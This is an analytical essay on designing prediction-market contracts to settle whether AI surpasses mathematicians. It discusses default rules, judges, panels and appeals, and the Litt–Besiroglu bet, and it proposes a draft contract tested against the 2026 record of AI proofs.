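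The contract must also freeze the models. Reeves thought that AI successes after January 10 shouldn't count, because in theory the systems could have improved by then. He doubted that a few weeks made a difference in practice, and he kept experimenting, but several months clearly would.

### Who wins if nobody can tell

A market may expire with neither a fair counterexample nor convincing proof of superiority, and its default rule then determines who gets paid. Litt's market resolves NO unless he thinks AI outperforms most professional mathematicians, whereas Reeves's challenge resolves YES unless someone finds a counterexample.

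Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 10 of them, the AI passes the contract's tests for YES and is in fact superior. In 40, someone finds a fair counterexample without being paid to look. In the other 50, neither happens, and the AI is superior in 20 of those and has an undiscovered weakness in 30. The chance that the claim is true is 30%, but the market price depends on how the contract resolves by default in those 50 futures.

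| Rule at expiry | Fair price of YES | Wrong outcomes in 100 | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO unless shown | 10 cents | 20 wrongly NO | NO holders |
| YES unless refuted | 60 cents | 30 wrongly YES | YES holders |
| YES unless refuted, after a paid challenge that finds 24 of the 30 hidden weaknesses | 36 cents | 6 wrongly YES | YES holders, slightly |

The default alone moves the price by 50 cents, even though every trader agrees about what the AI can do. A paid challenge brings the price close to the truth only if the challengers are good at finding weaknesses. If they found 6 of the 30 instead of 24, the price would be 54 cents, and the bounty would have achieved little.

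NO holders already have some reason to search for a counterexample, but usually not enough. A trader who bought 1,000 NO shares at 30 cents each would gain $700 if one were found. A week of a specialist's time costs about $2,500 at $10,000 a month, and the other NO holders would profit from her work without paying for it. If a week of searching has a 5% chance of success, the prize has to be at least $50,000 for the search to break even on average. The platform could pay this from trading fees, so that neither side controls the budget.

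Submissions should close well before the market expires. A challenger who has found a weakness can profit by quietly buying NO and revealing the problem at the last minute, when nobody has time to check whether it is fair. Reeves accepted submissions until the deadline and was still "agonizing" over one two weeks later. Allowing two months for checking would have been safer. During that time, someone other than the challenger would have had to solve the problem without AI, while the frozen models attempted it.

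A NO default works better for a market on a single theorem. Failures can't prove that AI is unable to settle P versus NP, but the resolution of a market with an expiry date depends only on whether AI has settled it by then. If nobody has announced a proof, NO is almost certainly right. For a claim about every problem, the same default would make YES impossible unless the contract accepts something less than proof.

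## Evidence from expert judgment

If a market's creator can't require proof that AI is superhuman at mathematics, they can name a trusted mathematician to judge the question when the market expires.

Expert judgment is appealing because nobody has to foresee everything. The people who wrote markets on famous theorems didn't expect a proof 17 million lines long, and people who bet on FrontierMath didn't expect Epoch AI to correct or remove 42% of its problems. When something like this happens, a mathematician can ask what the traders meant to bet on. Scott Alexander, who writes *Mantic Monday*, thinks that prediction market platforms already obsess over detailed criteria, but that this is never enough because you can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand.

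When a market relies on one person's judgment, traders can take a known judge into account, but the market still needs a clear question and a deadline. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten defended a Manifold market that depended on one man's assessment of a disputed hospital explosion, because traders could decide for themselves whether he was fair. The commenter was more worried that the man would rule on what informed observers thought likely rather than on what had happened, and that the market gave no date for his ruling.

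### The Litt–Besiroglu bet

On March 9, 2025, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt started a social media thread mocking inflated predictions about AI, which led to a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, according to Be Giant. At those odds, Litt breaks even on average if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding, because 0.25 × $750 equals 0.75 × $250.

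Besiroglu recorded the terms of a bet in a Manifold market, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025). By March 2030, the best AI models must be able to produce number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025. They must do original research without detailed mathematical guidance, using at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt will judge whether they have succeeded, although he is one of the two bettors.

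Traders asked whether a single paper would be enough. Besiroglu replied with ChatGPT's reading of the terms, and a trader asked why the market's creator was posting a chatbot's answer. Litt then said that the ability had to be repeatable, though one achievement on the scale of proving the Riemann hypothesis should also count. He explained that the bet was a proxy for the broader question of whether the best models have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians in research. The $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician write an *Annals* paper.

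The traders never settled how failed attempts count toward that budget. One asked whether it would be enough for a few thousand AIs to spend $100,000 each and produce a handful of good papers between them, or whether the average cost of a good paper had to stay under $100,000. If a model spends $100,000 per attempt and succeeds once in ten tries, each good paper costs $1 million, so the model would qualify only under the first reading.

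Litt changed his mind well before the deadline. In February 2026, he wrote that he now expected to lose and that he had misjudged even the models that already existed (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). The price in Besiroglu's market was 63% in October 2025 and 56% in December. By April 2026, two months after Litt, the market's judge, had said which way he expected to rule, it had only returned to 63%. Traders may not have wanted to tie up their play money until 2030, or they may have recognized that "expect to lose" can mean any probability above 50%.

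Litt conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced its ten solutions. The *Annals* hadn't accepted an AI-generated paper, and Litt said the models still hadn't met the condition, but he expected them to meet it very soon.

Conceding early cost Litt little. If he gave himself a 3% chance of winning, holding out was worth $30, or 3% of the $1,000 difference between winning $250 and losing $750. But 293 people had traded in the Manifold market by April, and they hadn't agreed to end their bets when he ended his. The market's terms also call for his judgment of what AI can do, whereas his concession was a forecast. A contract based on a private bet should therefore specify whether a concession resolves it. The market on the Olympiad bet did this by accepting either party's acknowledgment.

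### One *Annals* paper or any *Annals* paper

Litt told Be Giant that AI had improved faster than he expected. He had also assumed that if models could produce one *Annals* paper, they could produce any *Annals* paper, which he now called "definitely not true". He said the models' high-quality work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. The models still lacked many skills that people use, but they could often do without those skills because they were so far ahead in others, such as knowledge of the literature.

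AI was therefore close to passing the test, although Litt still considered the claim behind it false. A person who writes an *Annals* paper has usually built up a wide range of skills, so the test is a fair proxy when applied to people. AI could write such a paper without first building up the same range of skills. Christiano had expected the same problem with Olympiad gold medals.

Some traders anticipated this in 2025. One pointed out that an AI could write an *Annals* paper by disproving a conjecture. Another, who goes by Bayesian, commented that some parts of mathematics are like chess and some aren't. Bayesian put the chance that AI would become competitive with mathematicians above 70%, but the chance that it would become dominant below 35%. Since a dominant AI is also competitive, these estimates imply that a competitive AI has a less than 50% chance of being dominant. A trader with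 those beliefs could buy YES at 63 cents while thinking that the broad claim was probably false.

Litt had raised this difficulty himself in the same thread, saying it wasn't clear how the market should resolve if models wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. He hoped the outcome would be more obvious, and otherwise meant to resolve the market in Besiroglu's favor. That is an admirable rule for a judge with money on one side. But the doubtful cases are mostly ones where AI is excellent in some areas and poor in others, so the rule gives a YES in the cases where the proxy is misleading.

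Before choosing a proxy, an author could try to describe the least impressive system that would pass it. For the *Annals* test, that might be a program brilliant at finding counterexamples but bad at everything else. Requiring papers from several parts of number theory, drawn at random when the market expires, would have excluded such a program.

The forecast behind Litt's concession has held up well. In October, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a result in number theory that is probably far above the usual *Annals* standard. The proof might satisfy the bet outright if the model produced it without mathematical guidance and for less than $100,000.

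### Litt's market for July 2028

In July 2025, Litt opened a Manifold market on the broader question, which he will judge himself and has promised not to trade in. Its opening line is about whether he will believe, three years later, that public AI tools have an absolute advantage over human mathematicians "in all areas of mathematical research". Further down, he promises to resolve the market YES if he thinks the tools "outperform most professional mathematicians (e.g. me)" on July 17, 2028, and NO otherwise.

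These two standards can give different answers. Suppose mathematics has ten areas with equal numbers of mathematicians, and AI is better than everyone in seven of them and worse than everyone in the other three. It then outperforms 70% of professional mathematicians, each judged in their own area, so the market resolves YES under the second standard but NO under the first. When a trader asked whether building theories counted, Litt replied that the question was about all areas of research, including definitions and conjectures. That favors the stricter reading, but he left the looser sentence in place.

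The price on Manifold was 34% in July 2025, with 84 traders, and 30% in August, with 87. Both figures are from a year before Litt conceded his bet, so they don't reflect what changed his mind.

A YES share in this market is a bet on Litt's future opinion, so traders have a reason to study what he writes. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, August 2026) describes an imagined future in which AI surpasses people but mathematics stalls. Models take over theory-building and conjecturing from 2029, after his market expires. Litt says explicitly that this isn't a prediction, but a trader could easily treat it as one.

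The same essay shows how a judge's taste might drift. Litt thinks the profession now misjudges the value of papers and theorems, because AI has made them so easy to produce. Three groups found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously, and at least two of them had used AI. A proof that would have amazed a mathematician in 2025 may seem routine to the same person in 2028. The bet reduces this risk by using the 2025 *Annals* as a fixed standard, but Litt would still have to remember how those papers seemed at the time. If he ranked twenty of them before trading starts, he would only have to decide at expiry where the AI's papers belong in the ranking.

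A judge can also become unavailable. If there is a 2% chance each year that he dies, falls ill or loses interest, the chance of losing him is about 6% over three years and 10% over five. He might also take a job at an AI laboratory, as Ernest Ryu did. Litt wrote his essay on the way home from a summit at OpenAI. A judge can learn a lot about the models at such an event, but he may also form ties to the company. A contract should name a successor and say which jobs or payments would disqualify the judge.

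### Letter against spirit

Alexander reports that traders use the word "rulescuck" for someone who predicts events correctly but loses on a technicality, and he describes several recent cases.

The most notorious case concerned Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who had vowed not to wear a suit until the war ended. Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether he would. He wore a smart jacket to the Pope's funeral, most news outlets declined to call it a suit, and the token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes ruled that it wasn't one. He kept dressing in that style, and reporters gradually began calling his outfits suits. The token holders then had to choose between their own precedent and the media's new usage, and they switched sides several times before settling on NO. A menswear writer said that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people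 wouldn't think of it as one.

Kalshi applied its rules literally in a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The market was to settle when a major news source published the figure. The *New York Times* published a number within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept the first number. A market based on benchmark scores could have the same problem, because Epoch AI has corrected scores after publishing them.

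In January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the United States announced that it would "run the country". Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and it resolved its market NO because the United States didn't quite seem to be trying to control territory. The definition was meant to make "invasion" precise, but it led people to argue about what the United States intended instead.

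Alexander thinks all but one of his cases were honest disputes over ambiguous rules. The exception is the vote on the Ukrainian mineral deal, which a group of YES holders rushed through. This suggests that a better voting system would have prevented only that one. He chose the cases because they were interesting, so they don't show how often disputes happen. Even if one market in a thousand ended in a dispute, the two platforms combined would have only about six a month.

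He also mentions a proposal to have language models write the rules, since they can readily produce pages of edge cases. This might help with markets about suits and invasions. But a longer list of cases doesn't settle what "superhuman" means in mathematics, and traders would have to read all of it to know what they were buying.

An expert could have ruled on the suit quickly, but someone would still have lost on a technicality or complained that the judge had ignored the rules. The contract can at least specify whether the rules or the market's purpose takes priority. For instance, it might make the written criteria binding whenever they give a clear answer and let the judge consider the purpose only when they don't. Litt's market does roughly the opposite, because his opinion is the criterion.

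### Voting by token holders

Polymarket lets a crowd of UMA token holders decide instead of an expert. Alexander describes two defenses against dishonest votes. Token holders want traders to trust the rulings, because the token loses value otherwise. And if someone buys tokens to force a false ruling, everyone else can profit by outvoting the attacker, because the losing side forfeits tokens to the winners.

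These defenses work only if honest voters hold enough tokens and vote. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, whose friend had tried voting, claimed that controlling the vote costs far less than the markets it decides are worth, and that one bad actor holds about 25% of the tokens. If that is right and everyone votes, the bad actor needs only about a third of the remaining tokens for a majority. If half of the remaining tokens go unused, about a sixth of the other half is enough.

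Claims about mathematics are especially poorly suited to this kind of vote, because voters can converge on the truth only if it is obvious. Token holders asked whether AI outperforms most mathematicians might well settle on the latest headline. A contract on such a platform could name a panel of mathematicians and resolve according to its published verdict, so that token holders would only have to confirm what the panel decided.

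### Judges who trade

A judge who owns shares in the market profits from ruling one way. For this reason, the creator of Manifold's market on typical conjectures doesn't trade in it, and Reeves didn't trade in his Manifold challenge. But Reeves does trade in his market on superhuman mathematics.

A judge who owns shares in the market can distort the price long before he rules. Suppose traders see a 30% chance of a clear YES, a 50% chance of a clear NO and a 20% chance of a doubtful case. If they expect the judge to split the doubtful cases evenly, a YES share is worth 40 cents. If they suspect he will call them all NO because he owns NO shares, it is worth 30 cents. He could then sell his NO shares at a profit before he rules.

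Reeves is open about his trading, which helps, and he has offered to hand over the final decision, but he would decide when that is necessary. A safer rule would automatically disqualify a judge who owns any shares a month before expiry.

Judges who don't trade can still care about the result. When Reeves announced his challenge in AGI Friday, the price was his own opening estimate of 67%, so a YES would have made him look like a good forecaster. Yet in January he suggested a payout of 25%. Litt gave up $750 when he could have waited. Both cases suggest that a judge with a reputation to protect can be trusted with small sums or play money. They are much weaker evidence about a market the size of the one on Zelensky's suit, where either side could gain millions by persuading or bribing one person.

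### How far mathematicians agree

Using several judges makes the result less dependent on one person's taste. How much this helps depends on how much mathematicians agree about what matters, and the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal.

After OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers said he would recommend the proof to the *Annals* without hesitation, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026). This was three months before Litt conceded, though the problem was in geometry rather than number theory. Thomas Bloom called the August results "big news" but rejected talk of AI replacing mathematicians, because the system had drawn on more than a century of theory. Litt wrote that month that it was unclear how interesting the flood of new papers was, though it included striking and significant results.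 Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians around the same time. Many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, and a fair number had found it helpful only in limited ways.

These experts don't clearly disagree about any single result. They differ more on what the results mean for mathematics as a whole, which is the question a market on superhuman ability has to settle. A panel should therefore vote on a written question, because otherwise Bloom's praise for the results could count as a YES vote.

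Two other markets use the profession's judgment without appointing judges. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* requires a majority of the mathematical community to accept a proof, and it stays open long afterward so that disputes can emerge. Nobody is likely to poll mathematicians, so the resolver will have to estimate the majority view. Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems* relies on Epoch AI's advance ratings of each problem. But it also counts breakthrough-level problems that Epoch adds later, so Epoch's editors can change the odds during trading.

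### Panels, percentages and appeals

The voting rule matters as much as the choice of judges. The table assumes that each judge is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and that the claim has a 60% chance of being true. It uses the pricing formula for a resolver who makes mistakes.

| Rule for YES | Wrongly NO when true | Wrongly YES when false | Fair price of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
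| One judge | 20% | 20% | 56 cents |
| Three of five judges | 6% | 6% | 59 cents |
| Four of five judges | 26% | 1% | 45 cents |

A simple majority of five judges is much more reliable than one judge. Requiring four of the five votes nearly eliminates false YES rulings, but it makes false NO rulings so common that the price falls 14 cents.

Real judges aren't independent, because they read the same announcements and talk to each other. If there is a 10% chance that something misleads all of them, and each is still right 80% of the time overall, a majority of five is right about 89% of the time, compared with 94% if they were independent. Even a very large panel couldn't do better than 90%. Choosing judges from different fields and collecting their votes before they confer should reduce this problem, but won't remove it.

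A claim about all areas of mathematics is also hard to judge because mathematicians specialize. Litt works mostly in algebraic geometry and number theory, so he would have to rely on other people's judgment for much of the rest. A panel could have five specialists rule on one field each, with the market resolving YES only if all five say the claim is true. But if the claim is true in every field and each specialist is independently right 80% of the time, the market would correctly resolve YES only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Having several judges per field would reduce the risk of error, but even three per field would require fifteen people.

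Published reasoning makes mistakes easier to find. Litt explained his concession, so readers can see that he was predicting a result rather than reporting one. Clay gives no reasons for its decisions on the Millennium prizes. Judges could also publish rulings on a dozen imaginary cases before trading opens, including an AI that excels in seven areas out of ten. Traders would then know which of his two standards Litt meant before they bet.

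Resolving to a percentage lowers the stakes of close calls. If Litt's confidence rises from 49% to 51%, a YES share in his market goes from worthless to a dollar. If the market paid out his stated confidence, the same change would add two cents, and traders would have little reason to lobby him. But a biased judge could shift every ruling by a few points without anyone noticing, whereas a false verdict in a clear case is obvious.

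Whether an appeal helps depends on how accurate the first judge is. Suppose the losing side always appeals, and the appeal panel reverses 90% of wrong rulings and 5% of right ones. If the first judge is wrong 20% of the time, the final error rate falls to 6%. If the first judge is wrong only 5% of the time, the error rate rises slightly, to 5.25%, because the panel reverses more right rulings (4.75% of all rulings) than wrong ones (4.5%).

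A market with a good panel should therefore allow appeals only on narrow grounds, such as a factual mistake, a misreading of the written question or an undisclosed stake. Manifold's moderators similarly leave defensible rulings alone. Anyone who appeals should also have to post a bond, as challengers do on Polymarket, and lose it if the appeal fails.

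## Where the kinds of evidence disagree, and a draft contract

A panel of mathematicians resolving a market in December 2026 on whether AI was superhuman at mathematics would probably have split. Its members would have agreed on most of the facts but not on which ones mattered.

### The verdicts of late 2026

People who say AI is superhuman at mathematics usually point to solved problems. djbinder claims only that AI is superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Aaronson (2026) goes further in *Every call*. While explaining why he took rumors about broken encryption seriously, he mentions "the newly superhuman AI mathematicians" as if nobody would dispute the description.

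Three days earlier, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described two proofs of a conjecture from the late 1970s called VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture is that computing the permanent, a number derived from a square table of numbers, takes more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in the table's size. Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof gives a stronger bound, so the two weren't simply copies. Because two companies' systems both settled a question this old, it's hard to attribute the result to one lucky run.

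Other mathematicians say yes only for some tasks. Peyré (2026), in *Le Jour où… « L'IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, accepts that AI finds proofs he would have missed, but he thinks asking whether people or machines are better at mathematics means little. For him, the best part of the job is noticing in conversation that one idea might explain two distant problems, then building a concept that others can use.

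The firmest denial that AI is superhuman at mathematics came in late August, when Schneier and Rafi (2026), in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". They sorted the results so far into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Timothy Gowers had similarly distinguished counterexamples from proofs that month, though he also credited the models with proving difficult statements, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*.

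The autumn results don't fit this sorting well, because most of them weren't counterexamples and at least one proof seems to contain a new idea. In October, OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for much of her career, told her husband, Aaronson, that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code". Roman Sauer recognized his own trick in two of the October solutions but still called them "deeply creative" in the reactions that Proofs and Prompts collected.

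A more durable objection is that solving problems is the wrong thing to measure. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes one of his best theorems as easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the "countable part" of mathematics and says that its real product is human understanding. On this view, even a perfect record on open problems would not prove the broad claim.

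Exposition is a clearer weakness. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Levent Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that he could check the AI's answer but would like "to be able to tell a story" about it. But AI can help people simplify its proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Ben Green found an elegant version of another October proof through conversations with OpenAI's Astra, and claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, used AI to shorten a version to three pages. The models may be able to explain proofs better than they do unprompted, but in these cases people still had to ask for a better explanation and recognize it.

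The same dispatch ran a November item headlined "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". Elliptic curves are a family of cubic equations, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. In September, Claude beat a record that had taken mathematicians years, Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. By October 17, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken it with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer reported. The AI-assisted searches relied on a technique that Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier. This is good evidence that AI hadn't surpassed the best mathematicians in every area, but one record is little evidence about the rest of mathematics.

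### Did the standards move?

Aaronson, who complained of a "shell game" in September, also proposed a test for it. The test is to imagine sending the past few weeks' news back twenty years and ask whether your past self would have called it the beginning of an AI takeoff. If so, Aaronson says, you have to accept that answer now.

One reply is that the early standards were poor proxies, as Litt's *Annals* test turned out to be. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a guide from the research group Rethink Priorities, calls a question misaligned when its literal wording diverges from its intent. A proxy can still be fine if it tells us enough about what the question's author cares about.

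Both sides can be right about different people. Someone who named a Millennium problem as the test and dropped it once AI solved one has moved the standard. Bessis argued in April, before the year's biggest results, that theorems were a bad measure, so he hasn't moved his. Christiano likewise wrote in 2022 that a gold medal would tell him less than the contest's hardest problem. Checking when someone first stated a standard can help distinguish a considered objection from an excuse.

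OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof covers a fluid under a smooth external force, and Aaronson notes that the case without a force is still open. A trader who raised this after losing would seem to be making excuses, but the objection would be fair if the contract had named the unforced case.

A contract must resolve by its original standard, even if everyone later agrees that the standard was bad. Its author can at best choose a proxy whose weaknesses are already known.

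### The evidence side by side

| Evidence | What it can establish | Cost of checking | How people can game it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Skill on a fixed set of questions | Minutes | Train on the questions, or report the best of many runs | Wrong answer keys, or scores at the ceiling |
| Count of solved open problems | A solve rate, if all attempts are on record | Low with Lean, otherwise days of expert time per proof | Pick easy problems and hide failures | The easy problems run out |
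| One famous theorem | AI's best achievement | A day with Lean, perhaps years without | Play down the human help | The theorem may be too hard for anyone, or unusually suited to AI |
| Cost and speed | Whether AI is cheaper or faster on what it solves | An audit of private accounts | Leave out failed runs, or choose a favorable price list | Nobody knows the human cost |
| Open challenge | That people can still do something AI can't | Hours per submission | Write trick questions, or hold a counterexample back | A failed search proves little |
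| Expert judgment | A view of the whole subject, including theory and taste | Cheap to ask, hard to audit | Lobby, hire or bribe a judge | Specialists know their own fields, and tastes drift |

On the December record, the top two rows favor YES. The famous theorems mostly do too, though the role of human help is disputed. The rank record would favor people in an open challenge, and the experts are split. The evidence that is easiest to check is almost all about solving problems, while theory-building and the choice of questions appear only in the expert row. An author who wants a verdict that outsiders can check therefore has to ask about solving problems and say so in the title.

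### A draft contract

The following draft contract is an illustration, and its numbers are starting points. Its title is "Will AI beat mathematicians' pre-AI record on open problems by the end of 2027?"

1. Comparator: the mathematical profession from 2015 to 2019. Before trading opens, auditors build a list of problems that were open at the start of 2015 and publish the share that people resolved in those five years. One AI system must solve at least twice that share of the drawn problems, with at least one solution in each of seven fields.
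2. Problem set: before trading opens, the platform freezes 1,000 open problems, 100 from each of ten fields, with exact statements in Lean. At least two independent teams must have tried and failed to solve each one. The auditors' older list follows the same rules, apart from the Lean statements.
3. Draw: on September 1, 2027, a public lottery picks ten problems from each field. If an AI has solved one since the freeze, it counts as solved for every entrant, provided that a published log shows that the run met clauses 4 and 5. Any other problem solved since the freeze gives way to the next one drawn.
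4. Help: each developer may submit one system before the draw, and an independent tester runs it. People may set it up and restart it after a crash, but they may not add mathematics. It may run code and read anything published before the freeze.
5. Budget: 30 days and $3 million for all 100 problems, including failed attempts, at the developer's public prices on the day of the draw. The tester prices an unreleased system like the developer's most expensive public model.
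6. Proof: the system must produce a written proof within the 30 days. By December 31, 2027, two independent checkers must accept a Lean version. Disproofs count, and so do proofs that the usual axioms can't settle the question.
7. Judges: five named mathematicians from different fields, with named reserves. None may hold shares in the market or take money from an AI company. They rule by majority on defective statements, forbidden help and whether the Lean version follows the written proof.
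8. Dates: the judges consider only proofs that met clause 6 on time. They rule by March 31, 2028, and later corrections don't reopen the market.
9. Default: if the test takes place, the market resolves NO unless the judges confirm enough solutions.
10. Fallback: if no test takes place, each judge estimates the chance that the best existing system would have passed by the end of 2027, and a YES share pays the median estimate.

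The title avoids the word "superhuman" because the test covers only part of mathematics. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators check that a headline makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria.

With this comparator, nobody has to guess what a team of Fields medalists could do. If people resolved 10% of the older list in five years, an AI would have to solve 20 of the 100 drawn problems in a month. Mathematicians get far more time, but most of them never worked on most of the problems. An AI with a true solve rate of 10% would reach 20 by luck about once in 500 tests, and one with a rate of 15% about once in ten. The condition on fields excludes a system that is brilliant in two areas and useless elsewhere, but a system that solves 20% of problems in every field would still meet it about 98% of the time.

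The baseline strongly affects how hard the bar is to meet. If people resolved only 3% of the older list, the bar would be six problems, a rate about equal to that of full solutions in OpenAI's October release. *Best practices for question writing* lists "failed parameter tuning" as one way a forecasting question can miss the uncertainty it was meant to capture. The auditors therefore have to publish the baseline before anyone trades.

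Vetting 1,000 problems is harder than finding them. Left to Solve, a website where people set AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems, 1,939 of them already stated in Lean. But Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate open problems, for example by asking for an absurdly distant digit of pi, and that nobody would learn anything from most such problems. The rule about two failed teams excludes such problems.

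Some problems listed as open also have solutions already. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős's questions changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, though mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Bloom had to decide what Erdős meant where a statement was unclear. The auditors should check for existing solutions and settle unclear statements before the freeze.

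ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is another possible source, since each edition is dated and keeps its ranks. But AI models produce the ranking, and only 148 of the 500 entries have a separately dated status note. The list has 117 problems under number theory and arithmetic geometry but only one under algebraic geometry, so a random draw from the whole list could include almost nothing from Litt's field. Drawing ten problems from each field prevents this, and drawing them late stops a laboratory from choosing the problems it is good at. A laboratory could still work on the entire pool in advance, but the pool has ten times as many problems as the test uses.

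Clause 3 counts problems that AI solves early, so that a very strong AI doesn't fail the test just because it has already solved the easier ones.

Having an outsider run the systems avoids most of the argument over who had the ideas. The budget averages $30,000 per problem, roughly the cost of three months of a specialist's time, but a system can spend more on the problems that look promising. Developers supply the computing, so the platform pays only for the tester, the auditors and the judges. The Lean version can be written after the 30 days and doesn't count toward the budget, whereas in the Erdős test the $300 had to cover it too.

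With Lean, the judges have much less to do than the thirty mathematicians who, according to Johnson, graded First Proof. The judges also never have to declare AI "superhuman". Metaculus' checklist warns against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because people under pressure tend to choose vague words.

Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer, not about what a named source reports, unless its author says otherwise. Clause 8 overrides that default, so a flaw found after the closing date, say in 2029, won't reverse any payouts.

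Metaculus also advises question writers to plan for surprises and for a source that disappears. The most likely failure here is that no developer agrees to take part. If the market then resolved NO by default, companies could decide it by staying away, and if it were cancelled, YES holders would lose the most when AI was strongest. Paying out at the judges' median estimate is less precise than running a test, but it gives nobody a reason to prevent the test.

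### The draft on the record of December 6, 2026

Suppose the draft had been in force with December 6, 2026 as its final date. The table compares each clause with the public record.

| Clause | What the record shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparator | People and AI resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in six months, but nobody has separated out AI's share or measured the baseline for less famous problems | Unknown |
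| 2. Problem set | Nobody froze a pool of this kind in advance | Unmet |
| 3. Draw | OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems | Unmet |
| 4. Help | Almost all the October results came from one agent and one prompt, but OpenAI ran it and published few of the prompts; Alpöge guided the Riemann proof | Unmet |
| 5. Budget | The October attempts cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each | Met |
| 6. Proof | Lean covers the Riemann proof and about 156 of the October results | Met for these |
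| 7. Judges | Nobody had appointed a panel | Unmet |
| 8. Dates | The proofs in row 6 were public and checked in time | Met |
| 9. Default | Nobody had run the test | Doesn't apply |
| 10. Fallback | Nobody had run the test, so the payout depends on judges' estimates | Unknown |

The most famous results count little toward a YES resolution. Clause 4 rules out the Riemann proof because of Alpöge's guidance. Aaronson estimates that the computing for Navier–Stokes cost $15 million or more, at least five times the draft's budget for all 100 problems.

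The fallback would apply, so the market would resolve neither YES nor NO. A judge could start from GPT-6 Astra's record on the 68 Erdős conjectures. It solved two on a budget of $300 each and five after spending about $3,200 each. If another tenfold increase in spending helped as much, Astra would solve about 18%, just under a bar of 20%. But two and five solutions are far too few to support a trend, and those conjectures may be harder or easier than the pool. OpenAI's unreleased model may also be much stronger than Astra. If the five judges gave 35%, 45%, 60%, 70% and 85%, each YES share would pay 60 cents.

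### What two honest resolvers could still dispute

People may not notice that a bet's wording is unclear until they have to resolve the bet. Rethink Priorities describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured meat product for less than $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to decide. At least four phrases in the draft contract could cause the same problem.

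Under clause 4, people may set up a system but "may not add mathematics". Suppose a developer's standard prompt includes forty pages of advice on proving theorems, written by number theorists. One resolver would call this setup, because none of the drawn problems appear in the advice and the developer could have put it in the training data instead. Another would call it mathematics, because the number theorists are telling the system which ideas to try. The draft could permit any text that the developer submits before the draw. That rule would be easy to check but would allow a lot of human help.

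"Defective" in clause 7 is also open to interpretation. Suppose the Lean version of a conjecture accidentally includes a trivial case in which it is false, and an AI disproves it in one line. A literal resolver would award the point because people bet on the frozen statement, while another would discard the problem because the AI hasn't answered the question that two teams failed to answer. The second reading is better, but traders need to know in advance that it applies.

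The judges must also decide whether a Lean proof "follows" the written one. Translating a proof into Lean often exposes gaps, which people or machines then fill. Supplying a missing inequality is clearly a repair. If the only fix is a new lemma that took three weeks to find, one resolver might say that the system hadn't proved the theorem within its 30 days, while another might accept the lemma as a repair because the overall strategy survived.

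Clause 2 requires that two teams "tried and failed", but mathematicians rarely publish their failures. A paper that proves a special case might count as a failed attempt at the whole problem or as a success at something smaller. Disputes over what counts as a failed attempt are the least harmful, because the auditors settle them before trading opens.

The judges could rule on examples of all four in advance. That would reduce a and b, the chances of a wrong NO and a wrong YES, but it would lengthen an already long contract. The Metaculus checklist advises removing any complicating detail that doesn't make a question more insightful. By that standard, the condition on seven fields is the easiest to drop if traders find the draft too complicated.

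### A bundle or a number instead

A bundle of narrow markets would avoid most of this. On the December record, a market on whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis resolves YES, as does one on a 95% score in FrontierMath's top tier. A market on whether AI would hold the elliptic curve record without human partners and one on whether three named specialists could defend the Riemann proof unaided both resolve NO. These results show readers where AI is strong and where it isn't, and someone like Bessis can ignore the theorems.

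The prices are harder to combine than the outcomes. Suppose three narrow markets trade at 60, 50 and 40 cents. Depending on how the events are related, the chance that all three happen could be anywhere from zero to 40%, and the chance that at least one happens anywhere from 60% to 100%. Finding the odds of a combination requires another market, and whoever writes that market has to decide which events to include, which reopens the argument over what "superhuman" means.

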